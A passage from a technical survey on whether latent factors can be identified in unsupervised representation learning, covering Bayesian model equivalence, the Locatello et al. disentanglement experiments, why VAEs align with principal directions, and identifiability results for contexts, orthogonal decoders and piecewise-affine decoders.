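Let M1 be the model in which the first object's position influences the second's, and M2 the model with independent factors W1 and W2 that each move both objects. Suppose their prior probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. If the data have likelihood L under one model, they have likelihood L under the other, and

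p(M1 | D) = 0.7L / (0.7L + 0.3L) = 0.7

The answer is 0.7 after ten images and after ten million. If each image instead favoured M2 by an average of 1%, a thousand images would multiply the odds on M2 by about 21,000, far outweighing the prior.

Adding a third model that makes different predictions changes the probabilities of M1 and M2 but not their ratio. Suppose the third model starts at 0.5, with M1 at 0.35 and M2 at 0.15, and the data reduce the third to 0.01. M1 rises to 0.693 and M2 to 0.297, so their ratio is still 7 to 3.

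The names of latent variables are a special case. Suppose the prior gives a model and all its renamed versions the same probability, as it should if the names are arbitrary. Their likelihoods are also equal, so their posterior probabilities are equal. With two latent variables, "variable 1 causes variable 2" then has the same posterior probability as "variable 2 causes variable 1", and neither can exceed one half, even if the data make it certain that one of the variables causes the other.

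The data can inform only the total probability of each class of renamed models. Three latent variables can be renamed in six ways, but for the graph V1 → V3 ← V2 these give only three different labelled graphs, because swapping V1 and V2 leaves the graph unchanged. The data can raise the combined probability of these three graphs to nearly 1, with each at about one third.

Units are different, because no prior can stay the same under every change of units. Such a prior would have to give a scale between 1 and 2 the same probability as one between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8, and so on without end, and these probabilities could not add up to 1. Any prior over models therefore makes some units more probable than others, and this difference carries over to the posterior.

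### Simplicity priors

A simplicity prior gives more probability to models with shorter descriptions, often in proportion to 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the description in bits. If M1 takes 100 bits to describe and M2 takes 103, M1 starts out eight times as probable as M2. If the two models are equivalent, no data will change that ratio.

Such a prior chooses between equivalent models, and its choice may be right, but the data provide no evidence for it. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier problems in which labels or interventions revealed the true factors and the simpler model turned out to be correct. The prior's choice also depends on the description language. A language in which a latent distribution without arrows has a short description favours M2, whereas one with a short expression for "draw an object at this position" favours M1.

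Penalties on the weights of a neural network can act as priors in the same way. Unlike a penalty on squared weights, a penalty on absolute weights can favour one rotation of the factors over another. A row of weights (1, 0) has absolute sum 1, and a 45° rotation turns it into (0.71, 0.71), with sum 1.41. If the prior density is proportional to exp(−sum of absolute weights), ten such rows favour the unrotated decoder by about 63 to 1. This preference comes from the prior and not from the images, but it might make training runs agree on the same factors every time, and that agreement could easily be mistaken for evidence from the data.

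### Score equivalence

The argument about posterior odds compares models with all their numbers filled in. In Bayesian structure learning, the aim is to compare whole graphs over observed variables when the parameters θ are unknown. The score of a graph S is p(S) · p(D | S), where

p(D | S) = ∫ p(D | θ, S) p(θ | S) dθ

Now the prior over parameters matters as well. For two binary variables, X → Y and Y → X can each represent any joint distribution. They are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same conditional independences. A score is called score equivalent if it always gives such graphs the same value. (Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering (2013), in *Learning Bayesian Networks*, call these graphs "isomorphic", which is not the sense of graph isomorphism used here.)

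Suppose the two graphs have equal prior probability and every unknown probability in them has a uniform prior. The data are two observations, (X, Y) = (1, 1) and (1, 0). Under a uniform prior, the predicted probability of an outcome seen k times in n trials is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so

X → Y: (1/2 · 2/3) · (1/2 · 1/3) = 1/18
Y → X: (1/2 · 1/3) · (1/2 · 1/2) = 1/24

Two observations appear to favour X → Y by 4 to 3. The reason is that uniform priors on the parameters of the two graphs express different beliefs about the joint distribution of X and Y. Heckerman and Geiger (1995), in *Likelihoods and Parameter Priors for Bayesian Networks*, give the condition that removes the discrepancy:

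p(θ₂ | S₂) = |∂θ₁/∂θ₂| · p(θ₁ | S₁)

This is the change-of-variables rule. It requires the two priors to represent the same belief about the joint distribution, each written in the parameters of its own graph.

For discrete variables the usual priors are Dirichlet distributions, which act like counts of imaginary observations. *Learning the Bayesian Network Structure* (2012) states the condition for this case: the counts for every variable must come from one imaginary dataset, with a fixed total size and a fixed joint distribution. One imaginary observation of each of the four combinations of X and Y will do. The calculation becomes

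X → Y: (2/4 · 3/5) · (1/2 · 1/3) = 1/20
Y → X: (2/4 · 2/5) · (1/2 · 1/2) = 1/20

Heckerman and colleagues point out that most choices of counts break score equivalence. They argue that a score should have this property if the arrows stand only for independences, but need not if the arrows stand for causes. Someone who believes that the distribution of a cause and the response of its effect are set separately, each uniformly at random, can legitimately infer the ratio of 4 to 3.

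Even so, the evidence does not accumulate. As the sample grows, the ratio of the two scores under uniform priors approaches

P(Y = 1) · P(Y = 0) / [P(X = 1) · P(X = 0)]

If X equals 1 with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.5, the limit is 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8 in favour of X → Y. In the limit, the data have fixed the joint distribution, so the 2.8 measures only how much more probable that distribution was under the prior for X → Y than under the prior for Y → X.

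## What happened when thousands of disentanglement models were trained

Locatello and colleagues also reported a large experiment in the paper that contained the impossibility theorem. They tested how reliably six published methods for unsupervised disentanglement worked on images whose true factors the experimenters knew.

All six are versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). For each image x, the encoder of a VAE outputs a normal distribution q(z | x), with a mean and a variance for each latent coordinate, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from a random draw. Training maximises the average over images of

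E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the KL divergence, which grows as q(z | x) moves away from p(z), usually a standard normal. This penalty limits how much information about the image the latent coordinates can carry.

The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually above 1, and AnnealedVAE lets the term grow gradually during training. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a penalty on statistical dependence between the latent coordinates, and two versions of DIP-VAE penalize correlations between them. Such penalties cannot identify the true factors by themselves, because the entangled factors in the theorem are just as independent as the true ones.

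### The experiment

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths per method, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. Every model had the same architecture and optimiser, and ten latent coordinates. The datasets were simple. In dSprites, a flat shape varies in size, orientation and position, and in Shapes3D, a coloured object stands in a coloured room.

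Six metrics compared each model's coordinates with the true factors. DCI disentanglement is high if each coordinate is useful for predicting only one factor. The mutual information gap (MIG) is high if one coordinate contains much more information about a factor than any other coordinate. A longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), added a seventh metric and an eighth dataset, which contains real images of a robot arm. It brought the total to over 14,000 models.

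As the penalties became stronger, random draws from the encoder generally became less correlated across coordinates, as intended. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and the means generally became more correlated, except with DIP-VAE-I, which penalises their correlations directly. Noise in the draws can hide correlation between the means. For example, if the means of two coordinates have variance 0.1 and correlation 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.9 to each, the correlation between the draws is only 0.09.

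### Seeds, settings and methods

Locatello and colleagues measured how much of the variance in disentanglement scores could be predicted from the training setup. On average, the choice of method alone explained 37%, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases a lucky run at a bad setting beat an unlucky run at a good one, and no method was consistently best.

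These percentages depend on what the study compared. The six methods are closely related, and with a wider range of penalty strengths, the settings would have accounted for a larger share. The 41% is more troubling for a user, who cannot reduce it by choosing a better method or setting from the study.

The user could still train many models and keep a good one if they could recognise it, but all the disentanglement metrics require the true factors. Locatello and colleagues therefore checked quantities that require no labels, including the reconstruction error, the KL term and the full training objective. Some of these correlated with disentanglement on some datasets, but there was no consistent pattern.

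Researchers could also find good settings on a dataset with labels and reuse them elsewhere. To test this, Locatello and colleagues picked a dataset, a metric and a seed at random and took the method and penalty strength that scored highest. They then compared a model with these settings and a new seed to a randomly selected model. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 trials in which the model with the chosen settings did at least as well. Choosing settings at random would give about 50%.

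| Where the setting was tested | 2019 study | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, same metric | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same dataset, different metric | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different dataset, same metric | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different dataset, different metric | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Only the first row is much better than chance, and it requires labels for the dataset being studied. Settings transferred well between dSprites and a version of it with coloured shapes, but poorly between other datasets. Even with a good setting, the user still has 50 runs of very different quality.

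*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a short follow-up, mentions a stability-based selection heuristic by Duan and colleagues but still calls unsupervised model selection an open challenge. Stability is informative only if the solutions that training settles on are also the disentangled ones.

### Did disentanglement help with later tasks?

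One argument for disentanglement is that a model later trained on the representation should need fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation and divided their accuracy after 100 examples by their accuracy after 10,000. The ratio is close to 1 when classifiers learn quickly from the representation.

Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably come with higher ratios. The journal version reports an exception on Shapes3D, where models with high DCI or MIG scores did better with 100 examples when the classifier used boosted decision trees. A high ratio can also be misleading. Some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios on a noisy version of dSprites because their accuracy was poor even with 10,000 examples.

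On dSprites and its variants, and to some extent on Shapes3D, disentanglement was correlated with higher accuracy overall, but the more disentangled models may simply have contained more information about the factors. Locatello and colleagues also caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so the experiment was a weak test of the benefits of good disentanglement. They cite other work in which disentanglement helped with fairness and abstract visual reasoning.

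### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem implies only that each unsupervised method must fail for some generative model. It does not predict how well a β-VAE will do on Shapes3D, and it would still hold if one of the six methods had scored perfectly on all seven datasets.

The experiments tested six related methods with one network architecture on simple images. The methods were unreliable under those conditions, but the results do not rule out another method being reliable on the same images. Some runs did score well. The distribution of the images cannot explain this, so the explanation must involve a match between the datasets and some bias in the training method.

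### Why VAEs line up with certain axes

With the usual standard normal prior, rotating the latent factors leaves the VAE objective unchanged if the encoder can output any normal distribution. Yet β-VAEs often produce coordinates that match the factors people would name. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) described the reason as "currently unknown".

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the effect to a computational shortcut, the use of a diagonal covariance matrix for q(z | x) in a standard VAE. The encoder can add a different amount of noise to each latent coordinate, but the noise in different coordinates must be uncorrelated.

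A small linear example shows why this matters. Suppose that the observation is (3 · z1, z2), where z1 and z2 are independent standard normals. If the encoder adds noise with variances σ1² and σ2², the average squared error due to the noise is

9σ1² + σ2²

Training cannot eliminate the noise, because the KL term contains −log σ1² − log σ2², which grows as the noise shrinks. While the noise is small, a given KL penalty corresponds to a fixed product σ1²σ2². If the product is 0.0001, the error is smallest, at 0.06, when σ1² = 0.0033 and σ2² = 0.03, so the coordinate with the larger effect on the observation gets less noise.

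Now rotate the latent factors by 45° and let the decoder undo the rotation. Both coordinates then have the same effect on the observation, and the error becomes

5σ1² + 5σ2²

which is at least 0.10. The model fits the data as well as before, but it has a worse training objective. An encoder with correlated noise could rotate the noise along with the factors and get the error back to 0.06.

Using a simplified form of the objective, Rolínek and colleagues proved that the error is smallest when small changes to different latent coordinates move the output in perpendicular directions. For a linear decoder, these are the directions in which the data vary most, as found by principal component analysis (PCA). For a nonlinear decoder, the alignment is local and can follow curved paths through the data.

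If z1 and z2 had equal effects on the observation, the error would be the same at every angle and the rotation could be random. In practice, training may end in one of a few solutions of similar quality. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, interpret the large differences between seeds as a sign of this.

Removing the diagonal restriction tests the explanation directly. When Rolínek and colleagues allowed correlated noise, the disentanglement score of a β-VAE on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) replaced the encoder's diagonal distribution with a more flexible one and kept the rest of the β-VAE the same. Over ten seeds, mean DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and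 from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. The flexible encoder can match the independent prior more closely, so the scores should have risen if independence produced disentanglement.

The diagonal restriction does not guarantee perpendicular directions in a nonlinear model, however. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives an exact condition for the best covariance matrix Σ of the encoder's noise:

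Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) · E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH]

Here d is the decoder, J and H contain its first and second derivatives, and s² is the variance of the noise in the observations. The directions are perpendicular at a point if JᵀJ is diagonal there. But the condition averages over nearby latent values and includes a second term, so off-diagonal entries can cancel and make Σ diagonal even where JᵀJ is not. Allen therefore describes the effect as holding in aggregate.

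### Small changes that destroy the effect

If VAEs succeed because the true factors happen to match local principal components, changing those components should make the VAEs fail. Zietlow and colleagues tested this by altering the images slightly without changing the factors behind them.

The researchers trained a β-VAE several times on the same dataset and selected the most disentangled and the most entangled result. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image. The pattern depended on the true factors and was meant to make the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled coordinates and harder from the disentangled ones. As a control, they added random noise with the same maximum size per pixel.

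The table gives mean MIG scores on Shapes3D over ten seeds.

| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.06 on the original images, so the β-VAE lost nearly all its advantage. Retuning the penalties recovered some of the lost score, but mainly in models that had stopped using some of their latent coordinates. Results on dSprites were less clear, because random noise also lowered the β-VAE's score, from 0.23 to 0.14. The altered images lowered it to 0.07.

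PCL, which is not a VAE and learns from the order of images in time, did about as well on the altered images as on the originals, so the factors were evidently still recoverable. SlowVAE also uses time, and its model comes with a proof of identifiability, but its score fell like those of the other VAEs. Its success on the original images seems to have depended more on the local structure of the dataset than on the assumptions of the proof. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real images have the same convenient structure.

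### Correlated factors

In the standard datasets, every combination of factor values is equally common. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when two factors are correlated, as foot length and height are in people.

The researchers first proved that training a VAE with a fixed, independent prior favors entanglement when the true factors are dependent. Rescaling each factor separately cannot make dependent factors independent, so only an entangled model can match both the prior and the data perfectly. When the factors are independent, entangled models fit no better than the disentangled one.

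The two-object example suggests which entangled model a VAE will learn. Suppose for simplicity that the observation is the pair of positions (V1, V2), with correlation 0.6. The table compares three sets of independent standard normal factors that generate this pair exactly. The "effects" are the coefficients of σ1² and σ2² in the error, and the last column gives the smallest error when σ1σ2 = 0.01.

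| Latent factors | Effects on the observation | Smallest error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise terms U1 and U2 | 1.36 and 0.64 | 0.0187 |
| Rotated noise terms W1 and W2 | 0.52 and 1.48 | 0.0175 |
| V1 + V2 and V1 − V2, rescaled | 1.60 and 0.40 | 0.0160 |

The sum and the difference are the principal components of this data, and using them as coordinates gives the smallest error of any rotation. A VAE trained on these observations should therefore learn one coordinate that moves both objects together and another that moves them in opposite directions. It would recover neither the two positions nor the noise terms of the causal model.

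Träuble and colleagues observed much the same pattern in images. They trained 4,260 models, most of them with the six methods from the earlier study, on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and the robot-arm images in which one pair of factors was correlated. When object size in Shapes3D was strongly correlated with viewing angle, typically one latent coordinate followed the line along which both increased, and another followed the perpendicular direction.

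The average entanglement score for this pair of factors was 0.38, against a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. It fell to 0.26 and then 0.13 as the correlation weakened, and to 0.08 without any correlation, so the models still separated weakly correlated factors fairly well. The proof concerns the best possible fit, which a trained model may not reach. The effect was smaller on the other datasets, where the scores under the strongest correlation were 0.17 against 0.13 on dSprites and 0.20 against 0.16 on the robot-arm images.

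A small amount of supervision removed much of the entanglement. With 100 labelled images, a linear regression from the two entangled coordinates to the true factors lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. This correction could fail for factors with no natural order, such as colour. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect DCI scores, even under strong correlation.

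### Results since 2025

No re-evaluation from 2025 or 2026 seems to be as large as the original study. Smaller comparisons suggest that average scores have improved but still depend on the seed. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a mean DCI score of 0.84 on Shapes3D over ten seeds for a new method, compared with 0.61 for FactorVAE. On the robot-arm images, the new method scored 0.46 and FactorVAE scored 0.24. But the new method's standard deviation across seeds on Shapes3D was 0.11, slightly more than FactorVAE's 0.08. In the tests by Simon and colleagues, the β-VAE had a mean of 0.53 on Shapes3D, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

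Choosing among training runs without labels is still a problem. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports markedly different encodings across ten seeds and gives results only for the seed with the lowest reconstruction error in each family of models, which it describes as a best case. Locatello and colleagues had already found reconstruction error to be an unreliable guide to disentanglement.

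The practical benefits also remain uncertain. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) introduces Cliff, a fully unsupervised method with competitive results on Shapes3D, but leaves to future work whether its representations reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks.

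## Assumptions that make latent factors recoverable without experiments

Much of the success of the VAEs in those experiments came from an unintended bias. Other research starts with an explicit assumption and proves which spurious solutions it excludes. In terms of the intersection rule, such an assumption restricts the latent distributions, the decoders or both. Four kinds of assumption have received the most attention. None of them requires an experiment on the system that produces the data, though some require more than unordered observations.

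### An observed context

Suppose that each observation x comes with a context u, such as a class label or the time of recording. Khemakhem and colleagues use contexts in the identifiable VAE (iVAE). It assumes that the decoder is invertible on its outputs and the same in every context, and that the factors are independent within each context, with densities of the form

p(zᵢ | u) ∝ Qᵢ(zᵢ) · exp(Σⱼ λᵢⱼ(u) · Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ))

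The functions Tᵢⱼ are called sufficient statistics. They stay the same in all contexts, and only their weights λᵢⱼ change. For a normal factor whose mean and variance both change, the statistics are z and z².

A second context can rule out a rotation. In the two-object example, suppose the noise terms U1 and U2 both have variance 1 in one context, but U1 has variance 4 in another. The rotated factors W1 and W2 are independent in the first context but have a correlation of 0.6 in the second, so they can't be the factors of a model that requires independence in every context.

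For a general decoder, the proof compares log densities. Without noise, log p(x | u) is the log density of the factors minus a term for how much the decoder stretches volume at that point. The stretching does not depend on the context, and neither does Qᵢ, so both disappear when we subtract a reference context u₀:

log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = Σᵢⱼ [λᵢⱼ(u) − λᵢⱼ(u₀)] · Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) + constant

The left side depends only on the data, so any other model that fits must satisfy the same kind of equation with its own factors. With n factors and k statistics each, the right side has nk unknown functions, and each context beyond the reference supplies one equation. The theorem therefore requires nk + 1 distinct contexts, whose weights must differ enough to make the equations solvable. Two normal factors with changing means and variances need five contexts, and ten such factors need 21.

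Solving the equations gives T(z) = A · T̃(z̃) + c, where z̃ are the factors of the other model and A is an invertible matrix. This rules out every model whose statistics aren't an affine function of the true ones, but A might still mix the factors. For example, if the factors are normal with variance 1 and only their means change between contexts, the statistics are the factors themselves. Rotating the factors then leaves them independent with variance 1 in every context, so adding more contexts can't rule out the rotation.

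A changing variance removes the mixing. The equations now give z1 = g1(z̃1) + g2(z̃2), and z1² must also be a function of z̃1 plus a function of z̃2. But z1² contains the product 2 · g1 · g2, which cannot be written as such a sum unless g1 or g2 is constant. So z1 depends on only one learned factor. For normal factors, the remaining ambiguity is order, shift and scale. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists the conditions for the general version, which are at least two twice-differentiable statistics per factor and a decoder with second-order cross-derivatives.

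An earlier method obtains contexts by cutting a time series into segments. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, train a neural network to predict which segment an observation came from. The best possible classifier depends on x through the log ratios above, so the network has to compute linear mixtures of the statistics, which linear ICA can then separate. This recovers each factor up to a function of that factor alone, and the function is not always invertible. If the segments differ only in the variances of zero-mean normal factors, the method recovers z² but not the sign of z.

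The assumption of independence within each context also determines which variables a method can recover. V1 and V2 are dependent, so they do not satisfy it. If the contexts change the distributions of U1 and U2 but not the causal equations, the iVAE recovers U1 and U2, which are the position of the first object and the part of the second object's position that the first does not explain.

Data can expose some violations of these assumptions. If the assumptions hold and there are more than nk + 1 contexts, all the log ratios must be combinations of the same nk functions, up to constants, so a poor fit would reveal a violation. We can also see from the log ratios whether the contexts vary enough. A decoder that changes with the context is harder to detect. If a different camera photographed each class of object, a flexible model might attribute the differences between cameras to the factors.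 *I Don't Need u* points out that the guarantee for training also assumes an infinitely flexible model and an encoder that can represent the true posterior, in addition to the usual infinite data and perfect optimisation.

### Restricting the decoder

Many datasets have no useful context. Gresele and colleagues instead restrict the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives whose column i gives the direction in which the observation moves when factor i changes slightly. Their approach, independent mechanism analysis, requires the columns to be orthogonal at every point. They motivate it with several people talking in a room full of microphones. Each speaker's position determines how that voice affects the recordings, and nobody has fine-tuned the positions to one another.

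The columns are orthogonal exactly when the volume they span equals the product of their lengths. The average gap between the two is a measure of the violation:

C = E[Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂zᵢ‖ − log |det J|]

For the decoder (3 · z1, z2), the columns have lengths 3 and 1 and span an area of 3, so C = 0. After a 45° rotation of the factors, both columns have length √5 but the area is still 3, so C = log(5/3) ≈ 0.51. The condition therefore rules out this rotation even if the factors are Gaussian. It would not rule out the same rotation for the decoder (3 · z1, 3 · z2), because those columns stay orthogonal at every angle.

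Gresele and colleagues first considered an older criterion from causal inference, which requires the decoder's volume changes to be unrelated to the distribution of the factors. Darmois solutions always satisfy this criterion because their factors are uniform, so it can't rule them out, and a useful condition had to apply to the decoder itself.

Buchholz and colleagues compared three classes of decoder, with independent factors and no contexts.

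| Decoder | Condition on the Jacobian | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | Columns orthogonal and equally long | Identifiable up to order, sign, shift and a common scale |
| Orthogonal | Columns orthogonal | Locally identifiable; full identifiability left open |
| Volume-preserving | Determinant 1 | Not identifiable |

The conformal result allows at most one Gaussian factor. If f₁ and f₂ are conformal decoders for the same data, the map f₂⁻¹∘f₁ between their factors is also conformal. By Liouville's theorem on conformal maps, the only such maps in three or more dimensions are combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, rescalings and the inversion x → x/‖x‖². The factors' independence then rules out the inversion and every rotation that mixes the factors. There are far more conformal maps in two dimensions, and the main proof for that case assumes that the factors are bounded and their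 densities are bounded above and away from zero.

Volume preservation is a much weaker restriction than conformality, imposing one equation on the Jacobian at each point instead of n(n + 1)/2 − 1 (five for three factors). Fluid-like flows can therefore still produce spurious solutions, even if the observer knows the distribution of the factors. Observed contexts can compensate for this. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) cites a result by Yang and colleagues that requires only two observed classes when the decoder preserves volume.

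Orthogonal decoders lie in between. Buchholz and colleagues proved that any continuous deformation of such a decoder that leaves it fixed near the edges of the factors' range must change the data distribution or break orthogonality. This rules out the swirls described earlier. It does not rule out spurious solutions that no continuous path connects to the true decoder, and some exist. For example, if the observations are two independent standard normals, their polar coordinates r and θ are also independent, and the Jacobian of the polar decoder has orthogonal columns, (cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ). Buchholz and colleagues regard such cases as exceptional because they require data with rotational symmetry and a decoder that stops being invertible at the edge of the factors' range, here at r = 0.

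### Orthogonal effects with dependent factors

All the decoder results so far assume independent factors. In work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Simon and colleagues replaced independence with a condition on which combinations of factors can occur. Their theorem requires that

- the decoder is invertible and real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and stays so up to the edges of the factors' range;
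- its Jacobian has orthogonal columns everywhere;
- each factor is bounded and every combination of factor values can occur, so that after a change of scale for each factor the possible values fill a cube;
- the decoders in the model class satisfy an extra condition on joint variation.

The last condition concerns pairs of decoders f and g = f∘h that produce the same set of observations. Scaling the columns of each Jacobian to length 1 gives two sets of directions, which are related at each point by an orthogonal matrix R. If every derivative of R that involves only one factor, of any order, is zero at a point, then every mixed derivative must also be zero there.

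Under these conditions, the data determine the factors up to order and elementwise reparametrisation. The proof starts at the corners of the cube:

1. The map h between the two sets of factors takes the cube onto itself. Because it is smooth and invertible up to the boundary, it takes faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
2. Each face forces one column of R to be a coordinate direction, up to sign. Enough faces meet at an edge to fix all the columns, so along the edge R can only reorder and flip the directions. It cannot jump from one such matrix to another, so it is constant there.
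3. One edge for each factor meets at every corner. At a corner, all the single-factor derivatives of R are therefore zero.
4. By the condition on joint variation, the mixed derivatives are zero as well. An analytic function whose derivatives all vanish at a point is constant, so R is the same everywhere, and each learned factor depends on one true factor.

Suppose V1 and V2 each range from −1 to 1, every combination occurs although some are more common, and we observe both positions directly. The sum and the difference also have orthogonal effects. But when the sum reaches its maximum of 2, the difference must be 0, so their possible values do not fill a box and the theorem excludes them. The theorem does not apply to the original example, because normal variables are unbounded.

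The shape of the range can therefore determine which variables count as factors. Simon and colleagues use the example of a ball on a field, where horizontal and vertical position fill a box. If the ball instead stayed within a fan-shaped area, between two distances and two directions from a goalpost, distance and direction would fill a box, and under the theorem they would be the factors recovered.

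The condition on joint variation looks technical, but the theorem fails without it. Consider this map of the unit square to itself:

h1 = z1 + 0.1 · sin(πz1) · cos(πz2)
h2 = z2 − 0.1 · cos(πz1) · sin(πz2)

Inside the square it mixes the two factors. Now take a decoder f with orthogonal columns for which, at the point h(z), the squared length of column 2 divided by that of column 1 is

(1 + k)/(1 − k), where k = 0.1π · cos(πz1) · cos(πz2)

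Nash's embedding theorem guarantees that such a decoder f exists if there are enough observed variables. The Jacobian of f∘h also has orthogonal columns. The decoders f and f∘h produce the same data from different factors, and every combination of factor values occurs in both models. Only the condition on joint variation excludes this pair, because R is constant along all four edges but has a non-zero mixed derivative at each corner.

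A model class can satisfy the condition by containing only one of f and f∘h, but the data do not determine which one to keep. Simon and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that an effect that several factors have together but none has individually would be "a mechanism with no owner". They see the condition as ultimately a requirement on each decoder by itself, although as written it compares two decoders.

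Simon and colleagues define factors as orthogonal rather than treating orthogonality as a property to verify in a dataset. Some violations would still be visible. Only one factor changes along each edge of the cube, so any two edges of the data that meet at a corner must form a right angle. Away from the corners, two-factor data provide little evidence about orthogonality, because any smooth surface has orthogonal coordinates near each of its points.

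In their main experiment, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows (invertible neural networks) on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Flows without an orthogonality penalty fitted the data but did not recover the factors. With the penalty, recovery was often close to perfect, and about as good for dependent factors as for independent ones. The decoders that generated the data all had orthogonal columns, so the experiment confirms that the approach works when its main assumption holds. Enforcing orthogonality for large images without heavy computation remains an open problem.

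### Piecewise-affine decoders and clustered factors

Neural networks with ReLU units, a very common design, divide their input space into regions and apply one affine function (a matrix and a shift) in each. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) assume that the decoder is such a network and that the factors follow a Gaussian mixture. The learner sees no labels and doesn't need to know the number of clusters or the network's architecture. The factors may be dependent, even within a cluster.

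The simplest result requires the decoder to be invertible on some region of the observations. Within a small enough part of that region, a single affine piece produces the data, so their density matches that of a Gaussian mixture. Such a density is analytic, so its values on any small patch determine it everywhere. It also has only one decomposition into distinct normal components. If two models agree on the patch, their latent mixtures are affine images of the same mixture, and hence of each other. This excludes the bent rotations of the disentanglement theorem. Kivva and colleagues also show that a decoder that is invertible everywhere can be identified up to the same affine map.

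An affine map can still rotate the factors. With one cluster, the result is nearly uninformative, since any two normal distributions of full dimension are affine images of each other. The ambiguity shrinks to order, scale and shift if, for example, the factors are independent within each cluster and the ratio of their variances differs between two clusters. The clusters then serve as unlabelled contexts. If the variances are (1, 1) in one cluster and (4, 1) in the other, a rotation by 45° would create a correlation in the second, just as it did with two contexts.

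Kivva and colleagues stress that their models can approximate any data distribution. This is convenient for modelling, but it means that no finite dataset can refute the assumptions. It also weakens the guarantee, because a ReLU network with enough pieces can approximate the decoder of a spurious solution as closely as we like. Two models in the class can therefore have very different factors and produce almost, but never exactly, the same distribution.

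Wu extends the approach to decoders that are discontinuous or map several latent values to the same observation. The number of latent factors must equal the number of observed variables, and each affine piece, which Wu calls a branch, must be invertible by itself.

A one-dimensional example shows how recovery can fail. Let z come from a mixture of N(−1, 1) with weight 0.3 and N(3, 1) with weight 0.7, and let the observation be x = |z|. Replacing N(−1, 1) with N(1, 1) leaves the distribution of x unchanged, because the absolute value maps both components to the same distribution. But no affine map turns one mixture into the other, since every component has variance 1 and the means are 4 apart in the first mixture and 2 apart in the second. The two branches of the absolute value meet at x = 0 and overlap at every positive x, so no range of observations comes from one branch alone.

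Now suppose the decoder returns z when z is positive and 1 − z when z is negative. It is discontinuous at zero and still maps two latent values to every observation above 1, but only the first branch can produce observations between 0 and 1. On that interval, the observed density equals the latent mixture's density, which is enough to determine the whole mixture.

Wu's conditions generalise this:

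- No two combinations of a branch and a mixture component produce the same normal distribution. Both the true model and the learned one must satisfy this.
- Somewhere in the space of observations there is a boundary at which exactly one branch appears or disappears. With the condition above, this identifies the latent distribution up to an affine map.
- To identify the decoder as well, every branch needs such a boundary, and no affine map other than the identity may turn the latent mixture into itself.

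At a boundary where one branch appears, a complete affine copy of the latent mixture enters the data. Comparing the copies in two models gives an affine map between their factors. Different branches could give different maps only if the mixture had a symmetry, which the last condition rules out. Recovering the latent value behind each observation also requires an invertible decoder. Without one, we recover the set of possible values and their probabilities. Reducing the affine map to reordering, scaling and shifting the factors again requires a condition on the variances within clusters.

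Two unlabelled clusters are usually enough to satisfy the symmetry condition, while the iVAE needs more than 2d labelled contexts for d Gaussian factors. However, the cluster-based result requires the restriction on the decoder.

One can check most of these conditions on a trained model. For example, unequal cluster weights help to rule out symmetries, and sampling near the boundaries shows which branches appear alone. But the conditions on boundaries and symmetry concern the true model, so passing a check is informative only if the trained model's fit is nearly exact. The amount of data needed also depends on the margin by which the conditions hold. In one family of models, Wu calculated that the number of observations a test needs to distinguish the true decoder from a competitor rose from 29 to 29,211 as the mixture came closer to having a symmetry. Wu also proved that nearly equal data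 imply nearly equal models, provided that the conditions hold with a fixed margin and the models have limited complexity. The proof gives no rate, and Wu does not claim that training will find the right model.

### Factors that affect different observations

In many systems, each factor affects only some of the observed variables. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses this to separate factors without training a decoder to reconstruct the observations. It builds on LeJEPA, which trains an encoder to give consecutive observations similar representations while keeping the overall distribution of representations standard normal.

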